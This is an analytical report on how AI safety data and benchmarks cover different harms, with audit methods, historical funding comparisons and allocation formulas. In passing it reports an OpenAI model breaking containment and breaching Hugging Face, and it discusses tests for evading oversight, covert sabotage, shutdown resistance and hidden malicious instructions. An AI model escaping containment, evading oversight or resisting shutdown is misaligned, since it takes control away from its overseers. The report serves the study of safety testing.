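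The survey probably does better with harms spread thinly across many people, because its scale adds up losses across society. One expert, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, imagined 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 and lost a year's work to AI. Two hundred separate layoffs might never make the news, but the losses would total $10 million, which is substantial harm, the middle of the scale's five levels.

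### News, experts and tests compared

The next table compares the survey with the news figures from Allaham and colleagues' six-country study and with what is publicly known about testing. The scores out of 3 are Reuel and colleagues' averages for reports that developers published with new models in 2025. The scoring categories match only three of the seven MIT domains, so the other rows rely on company frameworks and research.

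| MIT domain | Share of news articles | Risks among the experts' five most severe | Published testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36% | Power centralization, competitive dynamics | Environmental costs 0.23, working conditions 0.06 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | Weapons and cyberattacks | OpenAI's framework and the EU code cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
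| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | None | Sensitive content 0.81, unequal performance 0.68, bias 0.57 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% | Dangerous capabilities | OpenAI's framework covers self-improvement, and the EU code covers loss of control |
| Misinformation | 19% | False or misleading information | Large gap in company research |
| Privacy and security | 15% | None | Privacy 0.23 |
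| Human-computer interaction | 9% | None | Emotional reliance in OpenAI's baseline tests since October 2025 |

News coverage matches the experts' views of severity fairly well. The two domains with the most coverage each include at least one of the experts' five most severe risks, and the two with the least coverage include none. Part of this match comes from the taxonomy, since a domain with six risks has more chances to have one in the top five than a domain with two. The experts also read the news, so the match isn't independent evidence that reporters have the priorities right.

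Domain totals can also hide large differences. PPC Land reports that the experts saw a 17 percent chance that environmental harm would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, yet only 2 percent of articles in Allaham and colleagues' 27-country study mentioned it. This comparison suggests that the press neglects environmental harm, but the experts' estimate is less reliable than most because so few of them rated this risk.

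Testing most clearly exceeds the experts' concern in the domain of discrimination and toxicity. None of the domain's risks is in the experts' top five, yet sensitive content has the highest score in Reuel and colleagues' study. Similarly, hate speech has the highest coverage ratio in the invented example because it is well known and easy to judge. The real coverage ratio is unknown because a score for how well a company reports its tests doesn't show what share of the company's data those tests make up.

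The dates are consistent with news influencing tests, since the news articles stop in October 2024 and most of the testing evidence comes from 2025. But the experts had seen another year of news by the time they answered.

Newspapers and websites then chose which of the experts' findings to emphasize. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) led with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The experts' definition of catastrophe also included purely financial losses. PPC Land gave much more space to energy use, inequality and the concentration of power. A safety team that read only the Axios article could come away with quite different priorities from one that read only PPC Land's.

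### The most reported harms get few tests

Socioeconomic and environmental harms receive the most pooled coverage of any domain, and experts consider two of them among the most severe, but they seem to have very little safety data. This is the strongest evidence that news coverage alone does not determine what companies test for.

The allocation model can explain this by giving them a low testability, as it does for job loss. But choosing that value after seeing the data doesn't test the model, because dividing each category's share of the data by its salience always produces testability values that fit perfectly. A fair check would measure testability first, for example by asking annotators to label a small trial set for each harm and recording how often they agree.

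For now, the best evidence comes from cases where either salience or testability varied much more than the other. Misinformation should be about as easy to test for in Hausa as in Swahili, but only Swahili had original data, because researchers had responded to an election. This supports salience as the explanation. Self-harm is the same subject in a single message or a long conversation, but OpenAI was testing single responses well before it simulated whole conversations. The delay suggests that testability matters too, although the lawsuits also drew attention to long conversations.

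For some socioeconomic harms, a lack of prompts may not be a failure. A chatbot that drafts a good contract has done nothing wrong, even if a law firm then hires fewer people. A company could measure how much of a lawyer's work its model can do, but it couldn't train the model to give a safer answer without making it worse at the job. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that model guardrails alone may not solve such problems, which may also need competition policy and labor protections.

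One could therefore leave job loss out of the reference weights for safety data while still treating it as a serious harm. In the invented example, this would lower the coverage ratio from 2.4 to 1.6 for weapons instructions and from 3.1 to 2.0 for hate speech. Removing an untestable harm can also make the neglect of a testable one more obvious. The ratio for emotional dependence would drop from 0.20 to 0.13, because it would make up a larger share of the remaining harms.

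A company could call any inconvenient harm untestable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) offers test creators a checklist for documenting the risks they left out. With that record, outsiders can at least dispute a decision to exclude a risk, which they otherwise couldn't distinguish from an oversight.

Some researchers deliberately take difficulty into account when they set priorities. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked areas of research on AI reliability and security by multiplying importance by tractability (how feasible progress is), each scored out of 5. An area with 5 for importance and 1 for tractability would get 5 points, while an area with 3 for both would get 9. Eight areas rated highly important were not considered tractable with $10 million over two years. Ranking areas this way is sensible when the budget is limited, but if every funder and company does it,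 they will all put the hardest problems last, and nobody will do the early work that could make them easier.

### Tests that came before the headlines

Dangerous capabilities are the opposite case, because OpenAI had been evaluating its models for several catastrophic risks since 2023 despite limited news coverage. By late 2024, AI system safety had received only moderate coverage, and existential risk very little. Even in Europe, which had some of the most coverage of existential risk, it appeared in only 9 percent of articles in the 27-country study. Coverage later increased somewhat. In July 2026, Axios connected the experts' warnings to a report from the previous week that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

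The allocation model can't explain early tests for risks with so little coverage, unless staff were paying attention to something other than the general news. Expected capabilities and specialists' concerns explain these tests better. In *Expert Survey*, six of the ten most promising approaches involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. However, such surveys aren't a fully independent check on companies, because company staff can take part in them. At least nine of the experts in the MIT survey worked for companies developing the most advanced AI.

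Even heavily studied technical subjects can have blind spots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 sets of tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Most kinds of risk were the main focus of at least one set, and nine sets focused on interactions between agents. But none checked whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarizes its earlier work to save space. For example, the summary might leave out a user's instruction never to delete files without asking.

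This gap fits the prediction about long conversations, but difficulty of testing doesn't explain it very well. A tester could put a rule at the start of a long task, wait until the agent had summarized its work, and check whether the agent still followed it. That takes longer than a single prompt, but the result is easy to judge. A more likely reason is that the failure had not yet attracted enough attention from the public or from test writers.

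### Which predictions hold up

The prediction about long conversations has held up well, but it may soon be out of date. Language models can now play the user in a simulated conversation, as OpenAI's have since 2026, which makes harms that arise in long conversations much easier to test. If salience and testability matter as much as they do in the allocation model, tests for well-publicized problems such as delusions should multiply first, and tests for the harmful meal plans should come later.

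The prediction about slow and thinly spread harms is only half right. Job loss and energy use build up gradually and affect huge numbers of people, yet they belong to the domain with the most news coverage. Reporters can cover a company's layoffs or a bank's forecast without waiting for a sudden disaster. Emotional dependence had fewer such announcements before the lawsuits. Being slow or thinly spread is therefore a better sign that a harm will be hard to test than that the press will ignore it.

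The three-way comparison can't test the prediction about people outside the rater pool, because all three sources have the same bias. The news articles were in English, 79 percent of the experts whose region is known came from Europe or North America, and the tests came mostly from large, well-known developers. A harm known only to Hausa speakers could be missing from every column of the table. The evidence for this prediction comes from the language gaps and disagreements among raters described earlier.

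The prediction about past news peaks remains unproven. OpenAI has kept its mental health tests, and some of its reports no longer cover sycophancy, but neither fact shows how many new examples the company is still writing.

Some cases make sense only when regulation is taken into account. The allocation model predicts many tests for AI-generated child abuse images, but British law made direct testing a crime, which left almost no practical way to test for them. Law can also guarantee tests for a harm that the news ignores. If a rule reserved 10 percent of the data in the invented example for emotional dependence, and the company divided the rest as before, the harm's coverage ratio would rise from 0.2 to about 0.5. Doubling its public attention would raise the ratio only to about 0.4. But laws on a subject don't always lead to published tests. Many countries have privacy laws, yet developers'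 reports averaged only 0.23 out of 3 for privacy in 2025.

Misinformation fits none of these explanations well. It gets a fair amount of coverage, experts consider false information one of the most severe risks, and a judge can check many false claims against a reliable source. Yet Strauss and colleagues found a large gap in research on it, and OpenAI's moderation tool had no category for it. Companies may treat factual accuracy as part of product quality and keep accuracy tests out of their safety data. They may also avoid political claims because any standard for judging them would anger somebody, as seems to have happened with bias.

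## How to audit the coverage of safety data

A coverage audit compares the contents of safety data with a stated standard for what it should contain. Researchers made similar comparisons long before chatbots existed, to find out whether public spending tracked the size of a problem or something else. Two American cases, one about pollution and one about disease, show how the method works and where it can mislead.

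### Expert rankings and an agency's priorities

In 1986, Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked a task force of about 75 EPA managers and experts to compare the risks of 31 environmental problems. Their report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), assessed each problem for four kinds of risk: cancer, other harm to health, harm to ecosystems, and harm to "welfare", such as damage to materials. In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared its rankings with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986. The table shows some of the results.

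| Problem | Public concern (rank out of 15) | Task force's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | High (1st) | Medium to low risk |
| Chemical plant accidents | High (3rd) | Medium to low risk |
| Outdoor air pollution | High (4th) | High to medium risk |
| Pesticides in food | Medium (7th) | High to medium risk |
| Indoor air pollution | Low (10th) | High for health, low otherwise |
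| Global warming | Low (15th) | Low for health, high otherwise |

Allen reported that the EPA's priorities and legal powers matched public opinion better than they matched the experts' rankings. The agency's Science Advisory Board reviewed the study in *Reducing Risk* (1990) and, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reached the same conclusion about the EPA's funding. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, listed detailed legal requirements, political and public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data among the obstacles to setting priorities objectively. Much of the public's influence may have come through Congress, which wrote the laws, rather than through officials following opinion polls.

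The task force never combined its four rankings, and global warming's position depended on which kind of harm was counted. Anyone who counted only harm to health would have ranked it near the bottom, as the public did. People auditing safety data also have to decide how to weigh different kinds of harm, such as financial losses and emotional harm, and careful counting can't determine those weights.

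The task force also judged risks "given existing levels of control", so a problem could rank low because the EPA was already controlling it. Likewise, a chatbot may almost never give instructions for making a bomb because its developer has trained and tested it heavily on that subject. An auditor who looked only at current failures might recommend cutting the tests that keep failures rare.

The public wasn't simply mistaken, either. In the polls, 76 percent called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16 percent thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their own health, so people seem to have known that the danger was local. Allen pointed out that the task force had left out things people reasonably care about, such as whether they chose a risk and whether it falls unfairly on a few.

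### Research funding and the burden of disease

Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) asked whether the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent more on diseases that did more harm. Of their measures of harm, disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) predicted funding best. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to disability or early death. DALYs explained 39 percent of the variation in 1996 funding across 29 diseases.

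In 1998, the year before that study came out, an expert panel had advised the NIH to give more weight to the burden of disease. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison for 2006 and found that the figure had fallen to 33 percent. It also found that a disease with twice as many newspaper articles got 13 percent more funding on average, and one with twice as many television reports got 19 percent more. Neither kind of coverage improved predictions of funding once the study accounted for DALYs, but the amount charities raised for a disease did. This is weak evidence about whether publicity mattered, because the study covered only 29 diseases and donors also follow the news.

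Their data can also be used to calculate coverage ratios directly, with shares of funding in place of shares of safety data. The table gives the ratios with DALYs as the reference weights and again with deaths.

| Disease | Share of funding for the 29 diseases | Ratio using DALYs | Ratio using deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 24.4% | 11.5 | 31 |
| Breast cancer | 6.0% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Injuries | 3.0% | 0.18 | 0.29 |
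| Depression | 2.8% | 0.17 | about 50 |
| Lung cancer | 2.2% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.6% | 0.09 | 0.08 |

AIDS and breast cancer look generously funded, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease looks neglected, whether or not the measure of burden counts disability as well as deaths. Depression got about a sixth of its proportional share when disability was counted and 50 times its share when only deaths were, because it disables millions of people but seldom appears as a cause of death. Death counts also miss some AI harms. An auditor who relied on them would probably conclude that companies test too much for emotional dependence.

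Past decisions can explain current funding better than need does. In *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021) studied 46 diseases and found that funding in 2008 explained 88 percent of the variation in funding in 2019. Disease burden in 2019 explained 29 percent, and added almost nothing to what the earlier funding already explained. Between those years, drug use disorders' share of the national burden grew by 58 percent, but research funding for them grew by only 25 percent after inflation. Eating disorders got $11 million in 2019, giving them a coverage ratio of about 0.13 among the 46 diseases. For safety data, this is a reason to audit the past year's additions separately from the whole collection, since old prompts can hide whether priorities have changed.

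Other researchers have reached different conclusions about the same agency. In *The persistence of very low correlations*, Carter and Gevorkian (2024) found that no measure of burden explained more than about 5 percent of the variation in funding in 2019. They compared plain percentages, whereas the earlier studies had used logarithms, which keep a few huge budgets from dominating the result. They also left out HIV/AIDS, because including it brought the relationship close to zero. By contrast, *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases* reported a strong relationship between funding for 107 diseases and the deaths and hospitalizations they caused. An auditor who can choose among such methods could reach almost any conclusion, so it is best to choose the categories, the measure of importance and the method of comparison before seeing the results.

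### The steps of an audit

An audit of safety data starts with a fixed taxonomy of harms. It should not be the company's own list, because an audit based on that list would not reveal harms the company never thought of. The taxonomy's level of detail also affects the results, as in the news studies, where energy use ranked first under one taxonomy and last under another. The auditor needs a category for items that fit nowhere else, and someone has to read those items.

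Next, the auditor sorts every item into the taxonomy. Existing labels are a poor substitute because people may have chosen them for reasons other than accuracy. Carter and Gevorkian note that after Congress increased funding for Alzheimer's research in 2016, some researchers added references to the disease to grants that had little to do with it. A company could just as easily appear to improve its coverage by relabeling old prompts. The auditor must also decide how to count an item that belongs in two categories, for example by counting it as half an item in each.

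Sorting tens of thousands of items usually takes a language model, so the third step is to check the model's work. Suppose a company has 20,000 safety prompts and a model files 300 of them under disordered eating. Experts check 200 of those 300 and agree with the model on 120, or 60 percent, which suggests that about 180 of the 300 belong there. They also check 2,000 of the other 19,700 prompts and find two that the model missed, which suggests that it missed about 20 in total. The best estimate is therefore that 200 prompts, or 1 percent of the data, concern disordered eating.

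The model in this example labeled more than 99 percent of the prompts correctly, yet its count was 50 percent too high. When a category is rare, false alarms can outnumber the real items even at a low rate. A single accuracy score for the whole taxonomy doesn't show this problem, so each important category needs its own check.

The fourth step is to choose reference weights. They can come from an expert survey, from how often a harm comes up in real conversations and how serious it is, or from a list of legal duties. News coverage would be a bad choice because the audit is meant to find what the news misses. The fifth step is to calculate the coverage ratio. If disordered eating has a weight of 4 percent, its ratio is 0.25.

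The last step is to report how uncertain the ratio is. In the example, the sample contains only two missed prompts, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 71. Combined with the uncertainty about the 300 flagged prompts, this gives a coverage ratio between roughly 0.2 and 0.3. But if one reasonable expert would give disordered eating a weight of 1 percent and another 6 percent, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 0.17. In this example, disagreement about the weights affects the ratio much more than counting errors do. A blind spot is most convincing when it appears under every set of weights a sensible person might choose.

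### Almost 200,000 questions and none about evading oversight

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) applied several of these steps to 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The researchers took their taxonomy from the EU's Code of Practice, which names 13 capabilities and nine harmful tendencies that matter for severe risks. Human experts labeled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers tried three language models on the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, so the researchers used it to label the full set.

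| Category | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Manipulation and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 17 | 0.004% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
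| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

Two more categories, collusion and conflict between AI systems, had no questions. Prandi and colleagues call the lack of questions about evading oversight and similar capabilities a fundamental blind spot.

However, most of the six benchmarks test general ability. MMLU, which supplied 59 percent of the questions, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA and Humanity's Last Exam also mainly test reasoning and knowledge. Such tests are unlikely to reveal whether a model hides its actions from the people supervising it. Only BBQ, which covers social bias, and TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, focus on a particular failure.

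The choice of benchmarks also lowered some of the counts. In their survey of what companies report, Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio, a biosecurity test, but it was not among the six. They wanted to examine the benchmarks that companies cite most often in public, and they acknowledge that companies also commission more specialized and often confidential tests. Their results therefore don't rule out that some companies test for evading oversight, but they do show that a company can't demonstrate compliance with the EU code with high scores on these six benchmarks.

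The 61.6 percent figure for hallucination is the average of its shares in six benchmarks, which range from 7 percent of BBQ to 93 percent of TruthfulQA. When the questions are pooled, hallucination accounts for a little over half of them. The categories overlap, so their average shares add up to about 136 percent, and an auditor would have to rescale them before computing coverage ratios. Most of the "hallucination" questions are ordinary MMLU exam questions, which count because a wrong answer is a false statement. Fewer than 1 percent come from TruthfulQA, which was designed to draw out falsehoods.

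We can't learn much about the rare categories from the check against human labels. If the model's counts are right, a sample of 597 questions had only about a 5 percent chance of including even one on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge. The high kappa scores come mainly from common categories such as bias. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for labeling errors to explain, which is probably true given what the six benchmarks contain. But someone would have to write a few dozen questions about evading oversight and mix them in with the others to test whether the model can recognize them.

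The results of an audit depend heavily on its taxonomy. The EU code doesn't say which capabilities and tendencies contribute to which large-scale risk, so the researchers decided for themselves. They linked harmful manipulation to hallucination, bias, persuasion and two other categories, and concluded that 88 percent of the questions were relevant to it. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, directly concerned manipulation or deception. On the same data, manipulation can therefore look like the best-covered risk or like one that is nearly absent from these benchmarks, and the second reading seems closer to the truth.

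### Counting whole benchmarks

Two other teams counted benchmarks instead of questions, which keeps a very large benchmark like MMLU from dominating the results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how much their designers already knew about the risks they were looking for. In 170 of them, or 81 percent, the designers chose both the type of risk and the prompts or other triggers in advance. Another 33 look for new versions of a familiar risk, for example by having software rewrite attacks until one works. Five test problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning but that safety researchers often overlook, such as how a model performs on data unlike its training data. Only two look for risks that nobody had foreseen.

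A fixed set of questions about a known risk lets a company compare this year's model with last year's, but it can't reveal a harm that nobody has named yet. The researchers did the sorting by hand and describe their exact counts as indicative, though only very large errors would change the overall picture.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared 40 benchmarks for AI agents with a list of ten risks. The table shows how many benchmarks had each risk as a main focus. Some benchmarks had more than one main focus.

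| Risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Interactions between agents | 9 |
| Memory and stored information | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in data | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Pursuing goals in unintended ways | 4 |
| Effects on the physical or digital environment | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

Tests for evading oversight exist despite the zeros in *Bench-2-CoP*, but they are separate from the general benchmarks that companies usually cite. The six benchmarks on autonomy cover self-replication, covert sabotage and resistance to being shut down, and one of them includes more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Robustness, which includes whether an agent acts on facts it has made up, is closer to a real gap, although seven benchmarks touched on it.

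Counting benchmarks gives a set with 188 examples the same weight as one with thousands. The total is also a poor guide to the quality of the tests. All nine benchmarks on interactions between agents, for example, ran in simulated or isolated settings and gave the agents only a limited set of tools. When the researchers ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks, the rankings hardly agreed, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A model that looks safe on one benchmark may do badly on the next, so a category with only one benchmark may still be poorly covered.

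The sorting is also less certain than in *Bench-2-CoP*. One researcher assigned all the categories, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change for 99.1 percent of the entries, but they had seen the researcher's answers, and the paper acknowledges that this probably makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Having a second person sort the benchmarks independently would have been a better check.

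None of these three teams set reference weights, so their results don't include coverage ratios. An empty category is easy to notice without weights, but whether nine benchmarks on interactions between agents are too many, or three on environmental effects too few, depends on how much each risk matters.

### Using prevalence as a weight

One possible source of weights is prevalence, meaning how often a kind of request comes up in real conversations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes combining it with test results:

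calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

If 1 percent of all messages are harmful requests of some kind, and a model refuses 90 percent of them, it will answer about one such request per thousand messages (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001).

The researchers applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, using refusal rates from AIR-Bench and prevalence from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Two rows of the table in their main text are wrong. The table lists calibrated frequencies of 0.0115 for violence and extremism and 0.0012 for sexual content, but calculating them from the other numbers in those rows gives about 0.0015 and 0.0090. The paper's appendix shows that the main-text table swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results but has their prevalences in the right rows. The next table uses the refusal rates from the appendix.

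| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Harmful requests answered per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The correction reverses the main finding, because sexual content, not violence, has by far the highest exposure. The general point still holds. The model's failure rate was about nine times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but its estimated exposure was about a thousand times as high.

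The calculation assumes that a model fails as often on real messages as on test prompts. AIR-Bench's prompts make a risky intention clear, but many of the sexual messages in WildChat may be harmless fiction. People who let researchers collect their conversations may also ask for different things than other users. The researchers acknowledge this kind of bias and present the numbers only as an illustration.

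A company can measure prevalence among its own users. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated how often three kinds occurred in ChatGPT, both as a share of messages and as a share of weekly users. The last two columns show the coverage ratios for a hypothetical company with the same prevalence and an equal number of tests for each kind.

| Category | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | Ratio, weighted by messages | Ratio, weighted by users |
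|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Psychosis and mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | 0.15% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Emotional reliance is slightly under-covered when measured by users and covered exactly in proportion when measured by messages. Users are probably the better unit for harms that develop over many conversations, because the number of people at risk matters, not how much they type. Conversations involving emotional reliance are hard to detect, so small differences between the ratios mean little with either unit.

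A company can also measure prevalence only for harms it has already defined and built a way to detect. OpenAI can estimate how common emotional reliance is because it has done both. If an auditor treated a missing estimate as zero, the harm would get no weight and could never count as a blind spot.

### Why frequency needs severity

Few people would defend distributing safety tests by exposure alone, because exposure doesn't measure severity. If a company used the exposure estimates for Claude 3 Haiku this way, sexual content would get about 90 percent of the tests and self-harm less than 0.1 percent, even though one bad answer about suicide can lead to a death and most unwanted sexual content does much less damage. Hardly anyone asks about biological weapons, so they would get an even smaller share, close to zero, regardless of how many people an attack could kill.

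An audit therefore has to multiply prevalence by severity, the amount of harm that a typical failure does. In the ChatGPT example, if a bad response did five times as much harm in a conversation about suicide or psychosis as in one about emotional reliance, the coverage ratio weighted by messages would rise from 1.0 to 3.7 for emotional reliance and fall from 0.6 to 0.4 for suicide and self-harm. The factor of five is invented, but leaving severity out is also a guess, because it treats failures in every category as equally harmful.

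Few test designers offer much help with judging severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the boundaries between levels.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* includes a rough example of how to estimate severity in money. It asks what copyright violations might cost a platform that gets 3.65 million messages a year:

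- About 1 percent of messages are attempts to get around the model's safeguards.
- GPT-4 Turbo gave in to 0.6 percent of such attempts when they concerned copyright.
- About 0.2 percent of alleged violations lead to a lawsuit.
- A typical court award is $31,591.

Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year, which the researchers round to $10,000. The first figure is certainly too high for this purpose because many of those attempts have nothing to do with copyright, but the estimate also leaves out people who ask for copyrighted text without tricks.

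The last figure is probably too low. It is the midpoint of the awards on a logarithmic scale, and awards ranged from hundreds of dollars to millions. Expected cost depends on the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull upward. The researchers' figures suggest that the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. If they do, the ordinary average is about 13 times the midpoint, and the yearly estimate rises to roughly $180,000. Many AI harms probably also involve a large number of minor cases and a few terrible ones, so an auditor who weights them by the typical case will underestimate them.

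Whether an audit should account for a product's number of users depends on who is doing it. In one study, researchers tested how chatbots respond to teenagers in mental health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, a GPT-5.6 model and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time, but the researchers estimated that the GPT model's potential harm was about 14 times as large because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. A regulator deciding which product to examine first should consider that difference, but a company deciding which of its own harms to test can ignore it, because the number of users affects all those harms equally.

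### Estimating how much is missing from the list

The methods described so far all compare data with a list, so they can't detect a harm that is missing from both. The Good-Turing estimate, a statistical technique, can give some idea of how often such harms would turn up.

Suppose that red teamers have found 500 failures and sorted them by type without using a fixed list. Some types came up dozens of times, but 40 came up only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

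number of types seen once / number of failures = 40 / 500 = 8 percent

To see why this works, suppose a failure picked at random from the 500 had been found last. The chance that its type would have been new is 40 in 500, because 40 of the failures are the only one of their type. The next failure should be of a new type about as often.

The estimate's margin of error depends partly on how many types came up exactly twice. If there were 20 of those, the 95 percent interval would run from about 5 to 11 percent. The 8 percent is a share of future failures, not of all existing types, so it could represent five missing types or five hundred very rare ones. It also doesn't measure how serious the missing types are.

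The estimate depends on what counts as a type of failure. If the team sorts failures into ten broad types, probably none will contain just one failure, and the estimate will be zero. If it treats every failure as its own type, the estimate will be 100 percent. The team therefore has to decide how finely to divide failures before it starts. Ideally, two failures should count as different types if the team would write a separate test for each.

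Above all, the estimate applies only to further failures found in the same way. If all 500 came from English-speaking contractors sending single messages, the 8 percent applies to what those contractors would find by sending more. It doesn't cover prejudices known mainly in South Korea or meal plans that become dangerous over four months. The failures should also be independent, but often they aren't. Some crowdworkers in Anthropic's early red-teaming project reused one template many times. Such repetition adds failures of familiar types, which lowers the estimate and can make a team appear to have found nearly everything.

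A company can check whether its estimate applies beyond its contractors by bringing in different testers. If the 8 percent estimate held more widely, about eight of the next 100 failures would be of new types. Suppose instead that clinicians who treat eating disorders talk to the model for several weeks, and 30 of the 100 failures they find are of new types. The estimate may still have been right for the contractors, but it would have badly understated what the clinicians' patients could run into.

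## How audit results could redirect testing and training

A coverage audit gives each harm category a ratio. To prevent as much harm as possible, a company also needs to estimate how much good another prompt would do in each category. If it simply moved effort around until every ratio was 1, then in the invented four-harm example it would put 35 percent of the safety data into job loss, which few prompts can test and training can do little to prevent.

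### Why effort should not simply match harm

Effort on almost any problem eventually brings diminishing returns. In an essay on research priorities, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that in a field with many problems, each doubling of resources should yield roughly the same benefit. He assumes that difficulty varies enormously, with about as many problems taking a hundred weeks to solve as taking ten, and that harder problems are no more valuable to solve. Solving the hundred-week problems then takes ten times as much work for the same benefit. A companion essay, *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), reports data on drug approvals and several other subjects that support this pattern.

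A harm category may resemble such a field because it contains many different failures, some much easier to fix than others. If so, the total benefit of safety data is

benefit = w₁r₁ ln x₁ + w₂r₂ ln x₂ + … + wₖrₖ ln xₖ

Here w is a category's reference weight, r is how far training can reduce the harm, and x is the category's share of the effort. A little more effort in a category adds benefit at the rate wr/x. If one category has a higher rate than another, the company gains by moving effort to it, which lowers its rate and raises the other's. The best division makes all the rates equal, which happens when

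best share = wr / (total of wr over all categories)

Without diminishing returns, the company would do best to spend everything on the category with the highest wr.

The table applies the rule to the four invented harms, using testability in place of r. Testability differs from r because a company might be able to measure a harm precisely without being able to train it away.

| Harm | Reference weight (w) | Testability, used for r | Share under the allocation model | Best share | Best coverage ratio |
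|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions | 0.25 | 1 | 61% | 51% | 2.1 |
| Hate speech | 0.10 | 1 | 31% | 21% | 2.1 |
| Emotional dependence | 0.30 | 0.4 | 6% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Job loss | 0.35 | 0.05 | 2% | 4% | 0.1 |

Emotional dependence gains the most, with four times its earlier share. Job loss has the lowest coverage ratio, at 0.07, but its best ratio is only about 0.1, so an auditor who looked only for the lowest ratio would have picked a harm with little room to improve. Job loss still accounts for 35 percent of the harm, and most of the remedy for it has to come from outside model training.

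The best share follows the allocation model's formula, with reference weights in place of salience. In this example, companies are right to write few tests for a harm that training can barely reduce, but wrong to treat public attention as a measure of importance. Correcting that mistake would do as much good as increasing the budget by 21 percent and dividing it in the old proportions.

Real returns may diminish faster than logarithmically. In an experiment in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), going from 600 to 1,000 safety examples cut a Llama model's unsafe responses from 2.75 to 1 percent. Going from 1,000 to 1,800 cut them only to 0.7 percent, although logarithmic returns would have made the second step slightly more useful than the first. The experiment varied the total amount of safety data, not the amount per harm, so it is only a rough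 guide. If the harm left in each category were inversely proportional to the effort spent on it, the best shares would be proportional to the square root of wr. The four harms would then get 39, 24, 27 and 10 percent, with emotional dependence still getting about a quarter.

Cotton-Barratt warns that the rule of logarithmic returns can break down near the beginning or end of a field. An empty category is at the very beginning, where the formula gives the first example infinite value. The argument also doesn't cover fields in which one discovery matters far more than the rest. A single failure that helped somebody build a biological weapon could outweigh thousands of others, so a company shouldn't cut its weapons tests based on this formula alone.

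### Setting a minimum for each harm

A company could act on an audit by reserving part of its budget for harms that get little attention. Otherwise, red teamers have good reasons to return to familiar ones. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an automated attacker that its developers entered in a competition. They compared several ways of choosing the kind of harm for each attack, and spreading attacks evenly over all kinds had the lowest success rate. They chose a method that first tried many kinds, then concentrated on those where attacks worked.

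That makes sense in a competition. But if a company judges its red teamers by how many failures they find, the same strategy will make them abandon the most difficult harms early. A minimum prevents this, but the red teamers will find fewer failures for the same money. The evidence that minimums make models safer is indirect. Kumar and colleagues' retrained models did worse on harms that made up less than 5 percent of the training data, but a direct test would compare two models that differed only in whether their developers had set a minimum.

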